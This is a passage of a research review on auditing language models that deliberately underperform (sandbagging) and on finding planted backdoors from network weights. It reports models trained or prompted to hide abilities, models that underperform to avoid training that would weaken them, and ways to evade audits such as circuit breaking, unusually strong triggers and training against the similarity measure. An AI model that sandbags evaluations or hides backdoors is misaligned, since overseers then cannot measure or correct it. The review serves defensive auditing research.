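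Models can also avoid the right answer itself. When Cacioli asked Qwen-2.5-7B for the option least likely to be correct, its accuracy in economics fell to 2.4%. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave the larger Llama-3.3-70B an incentive to answer incorrectly, and it scored 6.5% on a science test where guessing would give about 25%.

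### Four kinds of lock

*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) traces how the condition affects the model's answer. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B different *locks*. Each lock makes a model sandbag under one condition and answer honestly under another. The main tests used four-option school science questions.

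| Lock | How the researchers installed it | When the model sandbags | Accuracy when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An instruction, with no training | The instruction says to answer wrongly | 2–14% |
| Password | Fine-tuning on right answers with a password and wrong ones without | The password is absent | 0–4% |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for right answers normally and wrong ones under evaluation | The prompt announces an evaluation | 0–27% |
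| Circuit-broken | A password lock, then training that changes the whole internal state | The password is absent | 20–33% |

They trained each of the last three locks five times on every base model, which with the three prompt locks makes 48 model organisms.

All the prompt and password locks and two of the reinforcement-learning locks cut accuracy to 14% or less, so these 20 models do avoid right answers. In ten other reinforcement-learning runs, the model gave the same letter to every question once the prompt announced an evaluation. Repeating one letter earns the reward about three-quarters of the time and needs no interaction. Whether sandbagging involves an interaction therefore depends partly on what the training rewards.

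### Writing the condition and committing the answer

Tan and colleagues compare the residual stream at the last token of the prompt under the two conditions, using 40 questions. At each layer $\ell$, the direction $v_\ell$ from the average sandbagging state to the average honest state is the *sandbagging axis*. It splits the stream into two parts:

$$h_\ell = z_\ell\,v_\ell + r_\ell .$$

Here $z_\ell$ is a single number, the position along the axis, and $r_\ell$ is everything else, including what the model knows about the question.

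In their causal model, sandbagging takes two steps. Early layers detect the condition, such as a missing password, and write it onto the axis by changing $z$. A later layer then reads $z$ and $r$ together, determines the answer, and writes it into $r$.

The model can write the condition into $z$ without any interaction with the question, because $z$ can take the same value for every question. Choosing the answer does need an interaction, because that same value has to steer the model away from whichever answer is right, A or B. In the Paris and Lyon example, an early layer could write $z=1-2c$, and a later layer could multiply this by the evidence $s$ to get $zs$.

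To test the account, the researchers replace $z$ in a sandbagging model with its average value under the honest condition, $z^*$:

$$h_\ell \;\mapsto\; h_\ell + (z^*_\ell - z_\ell)\,v_\ell .$$

They call this edit a *reference graft*. Since $z^*$ is the same for every question, the edit carries no information about which letter is right. If the model's answers become correct, later layers must have combined the restored value with knowledge still present in $r$.

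The edit should work only within a window of layers. Suppose layer 15 is the last to write the condition, and layer 23 writes the answer into $r$. An edit after layer 12 fails because later layers write the condition again. An edit after any layer from 15 to 22 succeeds. An edit after layer 23 is too late because the answer is already in $r$ and the remaining layers no longer use $z$ to choose it.

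Some networks may have no point where the condition is fully written but the answer has not yet begun to form. An auditor has to edit several layers if these two stages overlap, and cannot edit between them if one layer does both in a single step.

### What a single edit recovers

The researchers measured recovery as the share of the gap between sandbagging and honest accuracy that the edit closed. Excluding the circuit-broken models, a single edit closed at least 70% of the gap in 28 of 33 runs, and median recovery was 96%. Those 28 runs were all three prompt locks, 12 of the 15 password locks and 13 of the 15 locks from reinforcement learning. The same edits also worked fairly well on a second set of science questions, where 25 of the 33 runs passed and median recovery was 82%.

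Of the 20 models whose low accuracy requires an interaction, 17 recovered. This is stronger evidence of an interaction than the studies of language switching provide, and it shows that in these models one side of the interaction lies along a single direction in the residual stream. It doesn't show which components combine the two sides, because gated neurons, attention or both could do so in any of the layers after the edit. An edit can also change a model's output through a direction that the model doesn't normally use, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge.

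The location of the strongest write is some evidence against this worry. The researchers measured which layer wrote most strongly onto the axis without any editing, and that layer predicted the layer where an edit worked best, with a correlation of 0.84. In the median run, an edit worked best one layer after the strongest write.

The other end of the window, where the model commits its answer, fits less well. To estimate this point, the researchers looked for the layer at which the values of $r$ suddenly became more similar among questions with the same chosen letter. In 13 of the 28 successful runs, an edit still worked after that layer. In all three successful password locks on Mistral, an edit worked only 11 or more layers after it. The sudden change may mark a provisional choice that later layers can still overturn. An auditor could use the writes to decide where to edit, but should not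 rule out layers after the estimated commit.

The method failed in different ways. One Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning kept writing the condition until after the estimated commit. A single edit recovered 44% of the gap, editing five layers recovered 76%, and editing every layer in the upper two-thirds of the network recovered 95%. In a password-locked Mistral model, which nobody had trained to resist the method, the writes and the commit both seemed to stretch over about 15 layers, and editing all the layers recovered only 16%.

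Editing more layers can also recover less of the hidden performance. In two Qwen password locks, one edit recovered almost all of it, while editing all the layers recovered about half.

### Locks that spread through the whole state

Circuit breaking is a training method that pushes a model's internal states away from their original values. Tan and colleagues applied it to models that were already password-locked. The training rewarded moving the whole residual stream at each middle layer to a direction unrelated to its original one when the password was absent, and penalised any change when the password was present.

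No single edit worked on any of the 15 resulting models, and the median recovery was 2%. Editing the axis in all layers at once recovered less than 10%. Each layer changes $z$ and $r$ together, so restoring $z$ leaves most of the damage. These models also scored close to chance, which suggests that they had lost access to the right answer rather than avoiding it. A developer can therefore hide an ability from this kind of audit with a known method and 300 steps of extra training.

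The researchers then tried a *context graft*. They ran a prompt containing the password, stored the keys and values that its tokens produced in every attention layer, and inserted them while the model processed questions without the password. Recovery was complete for both the ordinary and the circuit-broken locks. The researchers prove that it had to be, because later tokens in a transformer receive information about earlier ones only through those keys and values. Inserting them is therefore equivalent to putting the password in the prompt, apart from rounding. The result shows little about how the lock works inside, and an auditor without the password cannot repeat the graft.

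The real password was `|DEPLOYMENT-7731|`, but the stored keys and values of `|DEPLOYMENT-0000|` and `|GALVANIZE-9137|` also restored almost all of the ability. Leaving out the vertical bars reduced recovery to 60–70%, and the first few tokens of the password restored part of the ability. By the same proof, typing these strings would have the same effect, so an auditor could find a working password by trying strings of the right general shape. The models probably accept wrong passwords because their training data contained only the correct password or no password. Khilar's training data for backdoors included decoys, which encourage a model to be stricter about the trigger.

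Simpler methods may still work on a model that resists edits. Niyigaba and colleagues tested other circuit-broken models, based on Mistral, by starting the model's reply with a short phrase that committed it to giving the correct answer. The base version then scored 61%, but the version trained to follow instructions scored only 25%.

### Locks that involve many attention heads

A signal that lies along a single axis can still come from several components. Niyigaba and colleagues studied four models, with 20 to 70 billion parameters, whose prompts made them sandbag. They measured how closely the outputs of each pair of attention heads varied together across 400 questions, then grouped the most closely linked heads. Sandbagging weakened the links within groups in all four models, under each of four grouping methods.

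Disabling the heads that had lost the most links raised accuracy from 24% to 53% in Mistral-24B and from 27% to 65% in Qwen3-32B. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads in Mistral-24B left accuracy at about 22%. Honest accuracy fell by at most 1.25 percentage points in any model.

These results are compatible with Tan and colleagues' account, because many heads can write to the same direction in the residual stream. The links show only that two heads vary together, and the researchers say they have not established a causal relationship between the pattern of links and sandbagging. Mistral and Qwen also scored close to chance when they sandbagged, so a fixed preference for certain letters might explain some of their behaviour.

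Both methods compare sandbagging with honest behaviour, which is a problem for an auditor who has never seen the model behave honestly. Niyigaba and colleagues point out that someone who already had the password would not need to recover the ability. For locked models, they therefore use replies with a prefilled opening phrase in place of honest ones. On two password-locked Mistral models, a small trained adjustment to the selected heads then gave about 52% accuracy, compared with 18–28% for full fine-tuning on the same few demonstrations.

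Mack, Panickssery and Turner (2026) search for small changes that unlock an ability. According to Tan and colleagues, Mack and colleagues apply a tensor decomposition to part of the model's computation and use it to select adapters for attention's output matrices across a range of layers. Each adapter has rank one, so it reads one direction in the attention heads' outputs and writes along one direction in the residual stream. The amount it writes depends on what it reads, so it can vary with the question, while Tan and colleagues' edit always restores the same value.

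The method recovered abilities in password-locked and other fine-tuned models, but Mack and colleagues did not test it on circuit-broken ones. These results suggest that auditors can use decompositions like those proposed for polynomial networks without first redesigning the network. However, an adapter that unlocks an ability may bypass the lock, so finding one doesn't show that the lock uses the directions the adapter reads from and writes to.

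### The auditing games

These experiments use models that the researchers know are sandbagging. Finding such models among harmless ones is harder, and in December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic, published a test of this task. In these auditing games, run by Taylor and colleagues, a red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to say which were sandbagging and on which tasks.

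The red team trained the sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, from Llama-3.3-70B to imitate the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Cedar did this on most tasks unless the prompt began with a string of unused tokens. Oak did it only on computer security challenges, and its password was hard to notice. Oak performed well if its tool descriptions were indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

The blue team first had 160 hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and train linear probes. It then had 80 hours in which it could also train the models. The table shows the team's reported probability that each model was sandbagging.

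| Model | What the red team had made | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on security challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team probably exaggerated some of these numbers, because winning required at least 90% for every sandbagging model and at most 50% for every harmless one. Even so, it judged only one model correctly before it could train them and two afterwards. In the first phase, it cleared Cedar and suspected all the others.

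Reading transcripts failed to expose Cedar because it made the ordinary mistakes of a weaker model. Cedar was trained to match the weaker model's probabilities for every possible next token, and it also imitated that model on tasks outside its training. A fixed push towards certain answers could hardly produce this imitation, so Cedar's payload must depend on the question. Its scores were also those of a real model, so a test for scores below chance would not expose it.

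Trying different prompts produced many false positives. Unrelated text, such as Bible verses, sometimes improved harmless models more than it improved Cedar. Yew looked suspicious because the blue team expected a model of its apparent size to do better.

The general deception probes came closest to finding a readable signal, but they worked on only one of the two sandbagging models, Cedar. The blue team trained them to distinguish activations from honest and dishonest role-play. Cedar's scores were high across many tasks, and later analysis showed that they fell when the password was present. Oak's scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when the password unlocked it. The double negatives of Baobab and Oak also raised the scores, as the red team had hoped, and the blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on them.

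Training worked best. The blue team fine-tuned a model on a single correct solution from a stronger model and looked for a large improvement on the rest of the task. After this training, Cedar did better than it did with its password. The team ran out of time to try this on security challenges, but in a later test, training raised Oak's score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. Training can therefore overstate how much a model was holding back. Training also improved harmless models. For example, Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train models on the evaluation task itself.

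The training has to resemble the task on which the model sandbags. Training Cedar on one science question improved its score on security challenges by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks barely affected its sandbagging. An auditor who does not train on the right task would miss the sandbagging in a model like Oak.

### Adding noise to the weights

Tice and colleagues proposed a method that needs no correct solutions. They add random noise to a model's weights, on the theory that noise will disrupt the sandbagging before it damages the underlying ability. An increase in accuracy would suggest that the model had been sandbagging.

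Taylor and colleagues tried a version of this after the games. At the best noise level, models prompted to sandbag typically reached about twice their starting accuracy. Cedar and Oak improved by an average of 9% on tasks where they sandbagged and 4% on tasks where they performed well, a difference too small to identify sandbagging reliably. Noise did no better in Niyigaba and colleagues' tests. Their two password-locked models scored about 16% with noise and at least 50% with a prefilled reply, and their two circuit-broken models scored almost zero with noise.

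### Sandbagging that nobody trained

Except with the prompt locks, researchers trained these models directly to sandbag. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes models that were not trained to deceive but underperform when given cues about what will happen to them after the evaluation.

Tan and colleagues' prompt locks are the closest evidence on whether such models also have a sandbagging axis. The prompt-locked models received no special training, yet a single edit recovered 85–92% of their ability, so the axis is probably not just a product of fine-tuning. But the prompt explicitly instructed the model to answer wrongly, so the early layers only had to pass on that instruction. A model that sandbags without being instructed to must first infer that it is being evaluated and that a high score would have bad consequences.

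*Propensities Please* (2026) sets up such a case. The model works on harmless data-analysis problems and is told that anyone who can solve them could also falsify research. It is also told that models with more than ten correct answers will undergo training that removes this ability and significantly weakens them, and that it has already reached ten. A model that doubts this has no reason to do badly. The trigger is the model's belief that the oversight is real, which the same text might produce in one model but not in another. An auditor could compute a sandbagging axis by comparing the same problems with and without the added text, but the axis would mix the effect of the belief with every other effect of that text.

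Taylor and colleagues expect that models without a built-in sandbagging policy could be easier or harder to catch than their own. Cedar and Oak did not have to reason about when to sandbag, because training had built the policy into their weights. A model without that training may have to reason in writing, where a monitor could read its plan. It might also have a clearer internal representation of its own deception, which would help probes detect it. But it might notice an attempt to recover its abilities and resist.

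The same doubt applies to the success of training. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), which introduced these models, found that a few good demonstrations are often enough to recover a locked ability, but cautions that naturally arising failures may differ.

Good demonstrations may also be unavailable when a model is more capable than its supervisors. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) studied this case in mathematics, science and programming. Fine-tuning on a weaker model's solutions disrupted the sandbagging, and reinforcement learning then recovered most of the remaining ability. The Decoder reports that the combination restored 88–99% of full performance (*Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*).

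This worked only if the models could not tell training from deployment. Models that could tell could perform well in training and keep sandbagging afterwards. Good performance during training is enough for an auditor who wants to know what a model can do, but a developer who relies on the model's work after training would still have a model that sandbags.

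## Whether reading polynomial weights reveals a planted backdoor

In a polynomial network, an auditor can calculate interactions from the weights, whereas the sandbagging experiments could not show which components carry out an interaction. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether this calculation helps to catch a backdoor. They planted a trigger in a small bilinear network and measured the change with *tensor similarity*, a number between −1 and 1 for how closely two networks' functions match. Calculating it requires the weights of both networks, but no data and no knowledge of the trigger.

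### A cosine between two functions

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by both lengths. The same idea works for functions if their outputs on all possible inputs take the place of the entries:

$$\mathrm{sim}(f,g)=\frac{E[f(h)\,g(h)]}{\sqrt{E[f(h)^2]\;E[g(h)^2]}},$$

where $E$ is the average over inputs $h$. If the networks have several outputs, each product becomes a sum over the outputs. The result is 1 only if one function is a positive multiple of the other.

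An ordinary behavioural comparison takes this average over real inputs. Tensor similarity takes it over Gaussian inputs, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Images made this way look like television static and have the same average strength along every direction, including directions that real images never use. A trigger absent from the real data therefore still affects the average.

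For polynomials, nobody has to generate the static, because the averages follow from a few known values. The average of $h_j^2$ is 1, the average of $h_j^4$ is 3, and the average of any odd power is 0. If $f$ and $g$ are outputs of bilinear layers with symmetric interaction matrices $Q$ and $R$, then

$$E[f(h)\,g(h)]=2\sum_{j,k}Q_{jk}R_{jk}+\Big(\sum_j Q_{jj}\Big)\Big(\sum_j R_{jj}\Big).$$

### Different weights for the same function

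This formula depends on the weights only through the interaction matrices, and those stay the same when someone rewrites a layer without changing its function. For example,

$$h_1h_2=\tfrac14\big[(h_1+h_2)^2-(h_1-h_2)^2\big].$$

One network can compute the left side with a single neuron, and another can compute the right side with two. Both have the same symmetric matrix, so their tensor similarity is 1. But the cosine similarity of their raw weights is only about 0.46, after adding an unused neuron to the smaller network so that the two lists of weights have equal length.

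*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, suggests looking for unusual averages, histograms and singular values in a model's weights. An attacker can change all of these without changing the model's output by doubling one of a bilinear neuron's two weight lists and halving the other.

In deeper networks, the protection against rewriting is only partial. A full correction would require writing out every coefficient, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues' layer-by-layer algorithm corrects for rewriting only within each layer. Suppose one two-layer network computes $h_1h_2$ and $h_3h_4$ and multiplies the results, while another starts from $h_1h_3$ and $h_2h_4$. Both compute $h_1h_2h_3h_4$, but their first layers have no product in common, so the algorithm gives a score of 0 and an auditor would get a false alarm. A score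 of exactly 1 still guarantees that the functions match up to a positive factor.

### A small backdoor worked out

Let a clean layer compute $f=a\,(u\cdot h)(v\cdot h)$. A backdoored version adds a product of the trigger direction $t$ and another direction $w$:

$$g=a\,(u\cdot h)(v\cdot h)+b\,(t\cdot h)(w\cdot h).$$

All four directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. For Gaussian inputs, the four readings are then independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of $f^2$ is therefore $a^2$. The average of $g^2$ is $a^2+b^2$, because the cross term contains each reading once and averages to zero. The average of $fg$ is $a^2$ for the same reason. With $a$ positive, this gives

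$$\mathrm{sim}(f,g)=\frac{a^2}{a\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(b/a)^2}}.$$

If the hidden product is half as strong as the clean one, the similarity between the two layers' weights is 0.894. On data without the trigger, $t\cdot h$ is zero and both layers give identical outputs, so comparing their behaviour gives a similarity of exactly 1, however large $b$ is.

### The house-number experiment

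Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained their network on about 73,000 greyscale images from SVHN, a collection of digits cropped from street photographs. The network, which had no bias terms, turned the pixels into 128 numbers, passed these through one bilinear layer of 256 neurons, and converted the result into a score for each digit.

After training the network normally, they trained it further on a set in which 10% of the images had a small black diamond in the upper-right corner and the label 9. The network then classified 96% of images with the diamond as a 9. Its accuracy on clean images was 85% in training and 81% in testing. Validation accuracy in their related runs without a backdoor was 83–85%, so an auditor with an earlier version of the network might have noticed a small drop, but the drop would not have pointed to a trigger.

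The researchers saved copies of the network before and after the attack and measured the similarity of every pair. They calculated the separation by taking the average similarity between copies from the same side of the attack and subtracting the average between copies from opposite sides. If a similarity measure does not detect the attack, the separation is near zero.

| What they compared | Separation |
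|---|---|
| Behaviour on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, score for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Behaviour on stamped images | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity, which doesn't use the trigger, clearly outperformed comparing behaviour on clean images. Comparing behaviour on stamped images gave the strongest signal, but only someone who already has the trigger can do that. Restricting tensor similarity to the score for one digit, called a *slice*, recovered about two-thirds of that signal. An auditor would not know in advance that 9 was the target, but could calculate all ten slices and look for the one that had changed most.

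Comparing slices can also miss tampering, because cosine similarity ignores scale. If an attacker multiplied only the score for 9 by ten, the network would label far more images as 9, yet every slice would still have a similarity of 1. The similarity for the whole network would fall, so an auditor needs to measure it as well as the similarity of each slice.

Tensor similarity has a modest advantage over raw weights here, but the experiment was easy for raw weights because all the copies came from one training run, so each neuron keeps its place from one copy to the next. Networks trained separately may arrange the same computation differently, and tensor similarity should have a larger advantage in comparing them.

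It is less clear how much of the success depends on a polynomial architecture. An auditor could estimate the same average for any two networks by running both on random static and comparing their outputs. In the worked example, 10,000 random inputs would measure the average squared size of the hidden term with a typical error of about 3%. For a product of eight different signals, which takes three bilinear layers, the error would be about 80%, because a few extreme inputs dominate the average. Exact calculation becomes more valuable with depth. The researchers report no comparison on static for the backdoored network, which had one layer.

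The payload was also a fixed label, so the trigger did not have to interact with the digit in the image and could act through its own square. A payload that depends on the image might be easier to detect, though no experiment has checked this. Suppose the trigger's signal is 5 and the evidence about the digit is 1. Their product is 5, while the trigger's square is 25, so the product needs a coefficient five times as large to change the score by the same amount. The larger coefficient would lower tensor similarity more.

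### Harmless changes move the score too

Before planting the backdoor, the researchers tested the measure on harmless changes to the training data. They trained a network on the digits 0 to 4 and then added one digit at a time. After adding 9, they continued training on the same digits as a control, then removed 9 and later put it back.

The slice for 9 divided the saved networks into two groups, with similarity close to zero between them. One group contained all networks from stages without 9, including the later stage from which the researchers had removed it. The other contained the networks from stages with 9, including the control. Longer training alone did not separate the networks, which is reassuring, but learning a digit did, and probably more strongly than the backdoor did. With the backdoor's separation of 0.43, the average similarity between networks from before and after the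 attack could still have been as high as 0.57.

A network can also change in ways that don't affect its test accuracy. The researchers trained another bilinear layer to add numbers modulo 113, and tensor similarity continued to change after accuracy on unseen sums had become perfect, because the network was still reorganising how it computed its answers.

Tensor similarity detects changes in a function, and a backdoor is only one possible cause. An auditor who receives a fine-tuned model already expects its function to have changed. To use the score as a backdoor test, the auditor would need to know how much it changes after a similar amount of harmless fine-tuning. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues give no such threshold or false-alarm rate for their backdoor experiment.

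The score can even reflect differences that don't appear on any permitted input. If an input $z$ can only be 0 or 1, then $z$ and $z^2$ are always equal, but their tensor similarity is 0 because $z^3$ averages to zero over Gaussian inputs. An efficient comparison of polynomials doesn't contradict Christiano and colleagues' result on circuits, because tensor similarity compares functions on all real numbers, while their defender only has to consider inputs made of bits. The same problem arises with language models, which receive tokens from a fixed list. Most Gaussian vectors don't correspond to any text, so two models could differ greatly on them while treating every possible prompt alike.

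The researchers tested how much the Gaussian assumption matters in a simpler task, where a network has to find the position of the second-largest of four numbers. They trained one-layer bilinear networks on nine kinds of input and measured how well tensor similarity correlated with a comparison of the networks' outputs on their own data. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for eight of the nine. It fell to 0.61 when the last number was always −10, which meant the last position was almost never the right answer. Many weights then had no influence on the result, but tensor similarity still counted them.

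Tensor similarity is sensitive to hidden triggers because it registers weights that have no influence on ordinary data, but this also makes it sensitive to harmless leftovers from training. Stronger weight decay, which shrinks weights that training does not need, may reduce the leftovers. The SVHN networks had a weight decay of 0.5 and the networks in the second-largest task had none, which may be one reason the measure gave such clear results on SVHN's house numbers.

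### Naming the trigger

In the backdoor experiment, the measure points to a digit but not to the black diamond. The researchers acknowledge that they demonstrate detecting changes more thoroughly than finding the components responsible for them.

The weights contain enough information to go further. In the worked example, subtracting the clean interaction matrix from the backdoored one leaves

$$\tfrac b2\,(t\,w^{\top}+w\,t^{\top}),$$

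whose eigenvectors reveal the directions $t$ and $w$. In a one-layer image network, an auditor could do this for the slice that changed most and display the leading eigenvectors as pictures. A diamond in the corner might then be visible, as stray pixels at the border were in Pearce and colleagues' digit networks. But the real difference would also include everything else that changed during the extra training, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues do not report trying this.

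Work on ordinary networks is further ahead on this point, since Khilar's scan identifies a word from the trigger. Training models to evade the scan kept the trigger out of its final result but did not erase it from the weights. In all eight such models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the network that the scan read.

Tensor similarity can also help an auditor recognise a change they have seen before. The researchers trained a second network from a different random starting point, saved it before and after it learned the digit 9, and subtracted one version from the other. They compared this difference with the original network at each stage. The similarity rose when the original network learned 9, dropped when it forgot it and recovered when it relearned it. An auditor could prepare differences for known backdoors in the same way and look for them in other networks.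 This would help only against attacks that resemble the prepared ones. The classifier for low-rank adapters has the same limitation.

### Auditing without a trusted earlier version

In the SVHN experiment, the researchers had copies of the network from just before the attack. A company that trains its own models may keep such copies and could check whether a stage of training changed the network more than it should have. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no trusted copy to compare it with.

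If the suspect is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the public model can serve as the reference, although the comparison will include all the intended changes. Otherwise, the auditor could train a clean network from scratch as the reference. This is possible in principle because tensor similarity doesn't depend on the order or scale of neurons, and it is encouraging that the difference carried over between random starting points. But two clean networks may differ in directions that their training data never use, so the auditor would need experiments with several clean networks to measure how similar they normally are.

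Tensor similarity requires a reference, but without one an auditor can still inspect the suspect network's own interaction matrix. In the worked example, that matrix has four nonzero eigenvalues, $\pm a/2$ for the clean product and $\pm b/2$ for the hidden one. The auditor can see both products but can't tell from the eigenvalues that the hidden one is suspicious. With a reference, the auditor can remove the clean product and has less left to explain.

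### Terms that Gaussian inputs barely register

A small coefficient can still produce a large payload if the trigger creates a strong signal. In the worked example, the clean output has typical size $a$. The table gives the trigger signal at which the hidden term reaches size $2a$ when the reading $w\cdot h$ is 1.

| Hidden coefficient $b/a$ | Trigger signal needed | Tensor similarity |
|---|---|---|
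| 0.5 | 4 | 0.894 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.995 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 0.99995 |

A Gaussian reading exceeds 5 in magnitude less than once in a million draws, so signals of 20 or 200 practically never contribute to the average. An attacker can therefore keep the similarity very close to 1 by choosing an unusually strong trigger. An exact calculation would still show the difference from 1, but harmless changes would easily hide it.

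Theory suggests that ordinary poisoning may produce such small terms without special effort. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analysed a neuron with one squared term and found that poisoned data activate this term. As the trigger gets stronger, the term's coefficient eventually shrinks as the inverse square of the trigger's strength.

Triggers of several words make the problem worse. Suppose a two-layer network multiplies three trigger signals by the evidence, with a coefficient of $0.02a$. If each signal is 5 and the evidence is 1, the hidden term is $0.02a\times125=2.5a$. But for Gaussian inputs, the four readings are independent, so the term adds only $(0.02a)^2$ to the average square, and the similarity is 0.9998.

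An auditor could compensate by changing the inputs over which the average is taken. If the variance along the trigger direction is $\sigma^2$ instead of 1, the similarity in the original example becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2(b/a)^2}}.$$

For $b/a=0.01$ and $\sigma=100$, this is 0.707. The auditor does not know $t$, but can find directions that are rarely active in ordinary data and raise the variance along all of them. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues' general definition allows this. Raising the variance would also magnify harmless leftovers in the same directions, and nobody has reported whether the trigger would stand out among them.

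For a single layer, the weights also limit how much a score can change under any trigger, including one nobody has thought to try, which is a stronger statement than a similarity score. If $D$ is the change in the matrix for one score, the score for an input of length $r$ can change by at most $r^2$ times the size of $D$. The size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An image of 32 by 32 pixels with values between 0 and 1 has a length of at most 32, so $r^2$ is at most 1,024. A change of size 0.001 could then move the score by at most about 1. The largest eigenvalue of $D$ usually gives a tighter limit, but ordinary fine-tuning may change the matrix so much that even this limit rules out very little.

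An attacker who knows the measure could also train against it by rewarding similarity to a clean reference. The measure takes little compute, which has been given as a reason it could serve as a training objective. A model that kept the backdoor could not score exactly 1, but it might score close enough to pass as a harmless fine-tune.

### Evidence beyond one layer

The backdoored network was simple even by the standards of small image classifiers. A single bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for an input and its negative, so the researchers' networks for finding the second-largest number reached at most about 50% accuracy on inputs distributed symmetrically around zero. According to Khilar, the TrojAI programme concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models with reference sets and gets much worse on large, complex architectures. That conclusion concerns other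 methods, but it is a reason not to assume that a result from one layer will carry over to larger networks.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues applied tensor similarity to a language model with two layers of bilinear attention and 2.9 million parameters. Across 101 saved versions of the model, tensor similarity showed phases of training that the other measures did not clearly separate. The researchers did not plant a trigger in this model, and it had no feed-forward layers, so the experiment could not show how attention and bilinear feed-forward layers jointly implement a backdoor. An auditor also can't convert a deployed model to run the test, because a bilinear layer has to be trained from scratch, as Tarasov and colleagues point out.

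As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a later study in which researchers planted a trigger in a bilinear or tensor network and tried to find it from the weights.

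## What it costs to expose or restrict interactions

Developers who build networks differently to make backdoors easier to find may lose some performance. How much they lose depends on whether they expose interactions or restrict them. Exposing interactions, as bilinear layers do, lets the network combine any signals, but only through products that an auditor can calculate from the weights. Restricting interactions means limiting which signals can combine, or where in the network they can combine, in the hope that a hidden conditional will be harder to form or easier to delete. In experiments so far, exposing interactions has required a few percent of extra training, while restricting them has required much more extra training or labelled examples of the bad behaviour.

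### The performance of polynomial transformers

In Shazeer's 2020 comparison of feed-forward layers, bilinear layers did better than ordinary ReLU layers and almost as well as SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues made a similar comparison using transformers with about 30 million parameters, trained on children's stories. The table shows each model's loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. ReGLU is a GLU that applies ReLU to one of its two readings.

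| | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needed 6% less data to match the bilinear model. But bilinear layers take less time to compute, so the difference almost disappeared when all three models trained for the same amount of time. More efficient code for SwiGLU could restore some of its advantage.

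Recent theory helps to explain why gated layers train well. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, study how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. They collect these numbers for all pairs of examples in a matrix $K$, the *neural tangent kernel*. Training corrects errors quickly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues and slowly along those with small ones, so the number of steps grows with the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. Adding a gate changes the matrix to roughly

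$$\tilde K_{ij}\approx K_{ij}\,\frac{x_i\cdot x_j}{d},$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two inputs and $d$ is their length. Training on one example then interferes less with examples unlike it. For instance, if two inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and the weight changes they produce have one of 0.8, the gate lowers the second number to 0.4. This brings the eigenvalues closer together and speeds up the later stages of training. It made little difference to the gap between performance on training data and on new data.

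The extra factor comes from the multiplication and remains even if the gate has no nonlinear function. This fits the small difference between bilinear layers and SwiGLU. The theory assumes two-layer networks so wide that training barely changes their internal features. However, Lyu and colleagues also measured a smaller eigenvalue ratio after adding gates to GPT-2.

A fully polynomial transformer also has to replace ordinary attention, which seems to increase the data needed for training more than replacing SwiGLU does. Riggs trained four models of about 500 million parameters on web text, combining SwiGLU or bilinear feed-forward layers with ordinary or bilinear attention, and compared how much data each needed to reach the same loss. The choice of feed-forward layer made almost no difference. The fully polynomial model needed about 4% more data than the model with SwiGLU and ordinary attention.

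This figure is uncertain for several reasons. The extra queries and keys in bilinear attention gave those models about 10% more parameters. Ordinary attention also ran much faster because its code is highly optimised, but Riggs excluded this difference by counting every training step as equally long. The polynomial models did much worse at the size of the smallest GPT-2. Riggs suspects that the training settings favoured ordinary attention at that size, but did not search for better ones. Riggs estimates that the overall difference is between 15% worse and 10% better.

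On long texts, bilinear attention could be cheaper. The product of its two scores equals a single dot product between longer vectors:

$$(q\cdot k)(q'\cdot k')=(q\otimes q')\cdot(k\otimes k'),$$

where $\otimes$ lists every product of an entry of one vector with an entry of the other. A head can therefore add up the contributions of earlier tokens once and reuse the total, instead of comparing each new token with all the earlier ones. With vectors of length 128, this takes less computation once the text exceeds $128^2=16{,}384$ tokens.

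An overhead of 15% could still deter a company, since *Training nGPT* recommends a design change to save about that much. Riggs's models were also far smaller than commercial ones. Riggs doubts that developers would use polynomial networks for their leading models if the overhead grew to something like 50% at larger sizes.

### Converting a trained model

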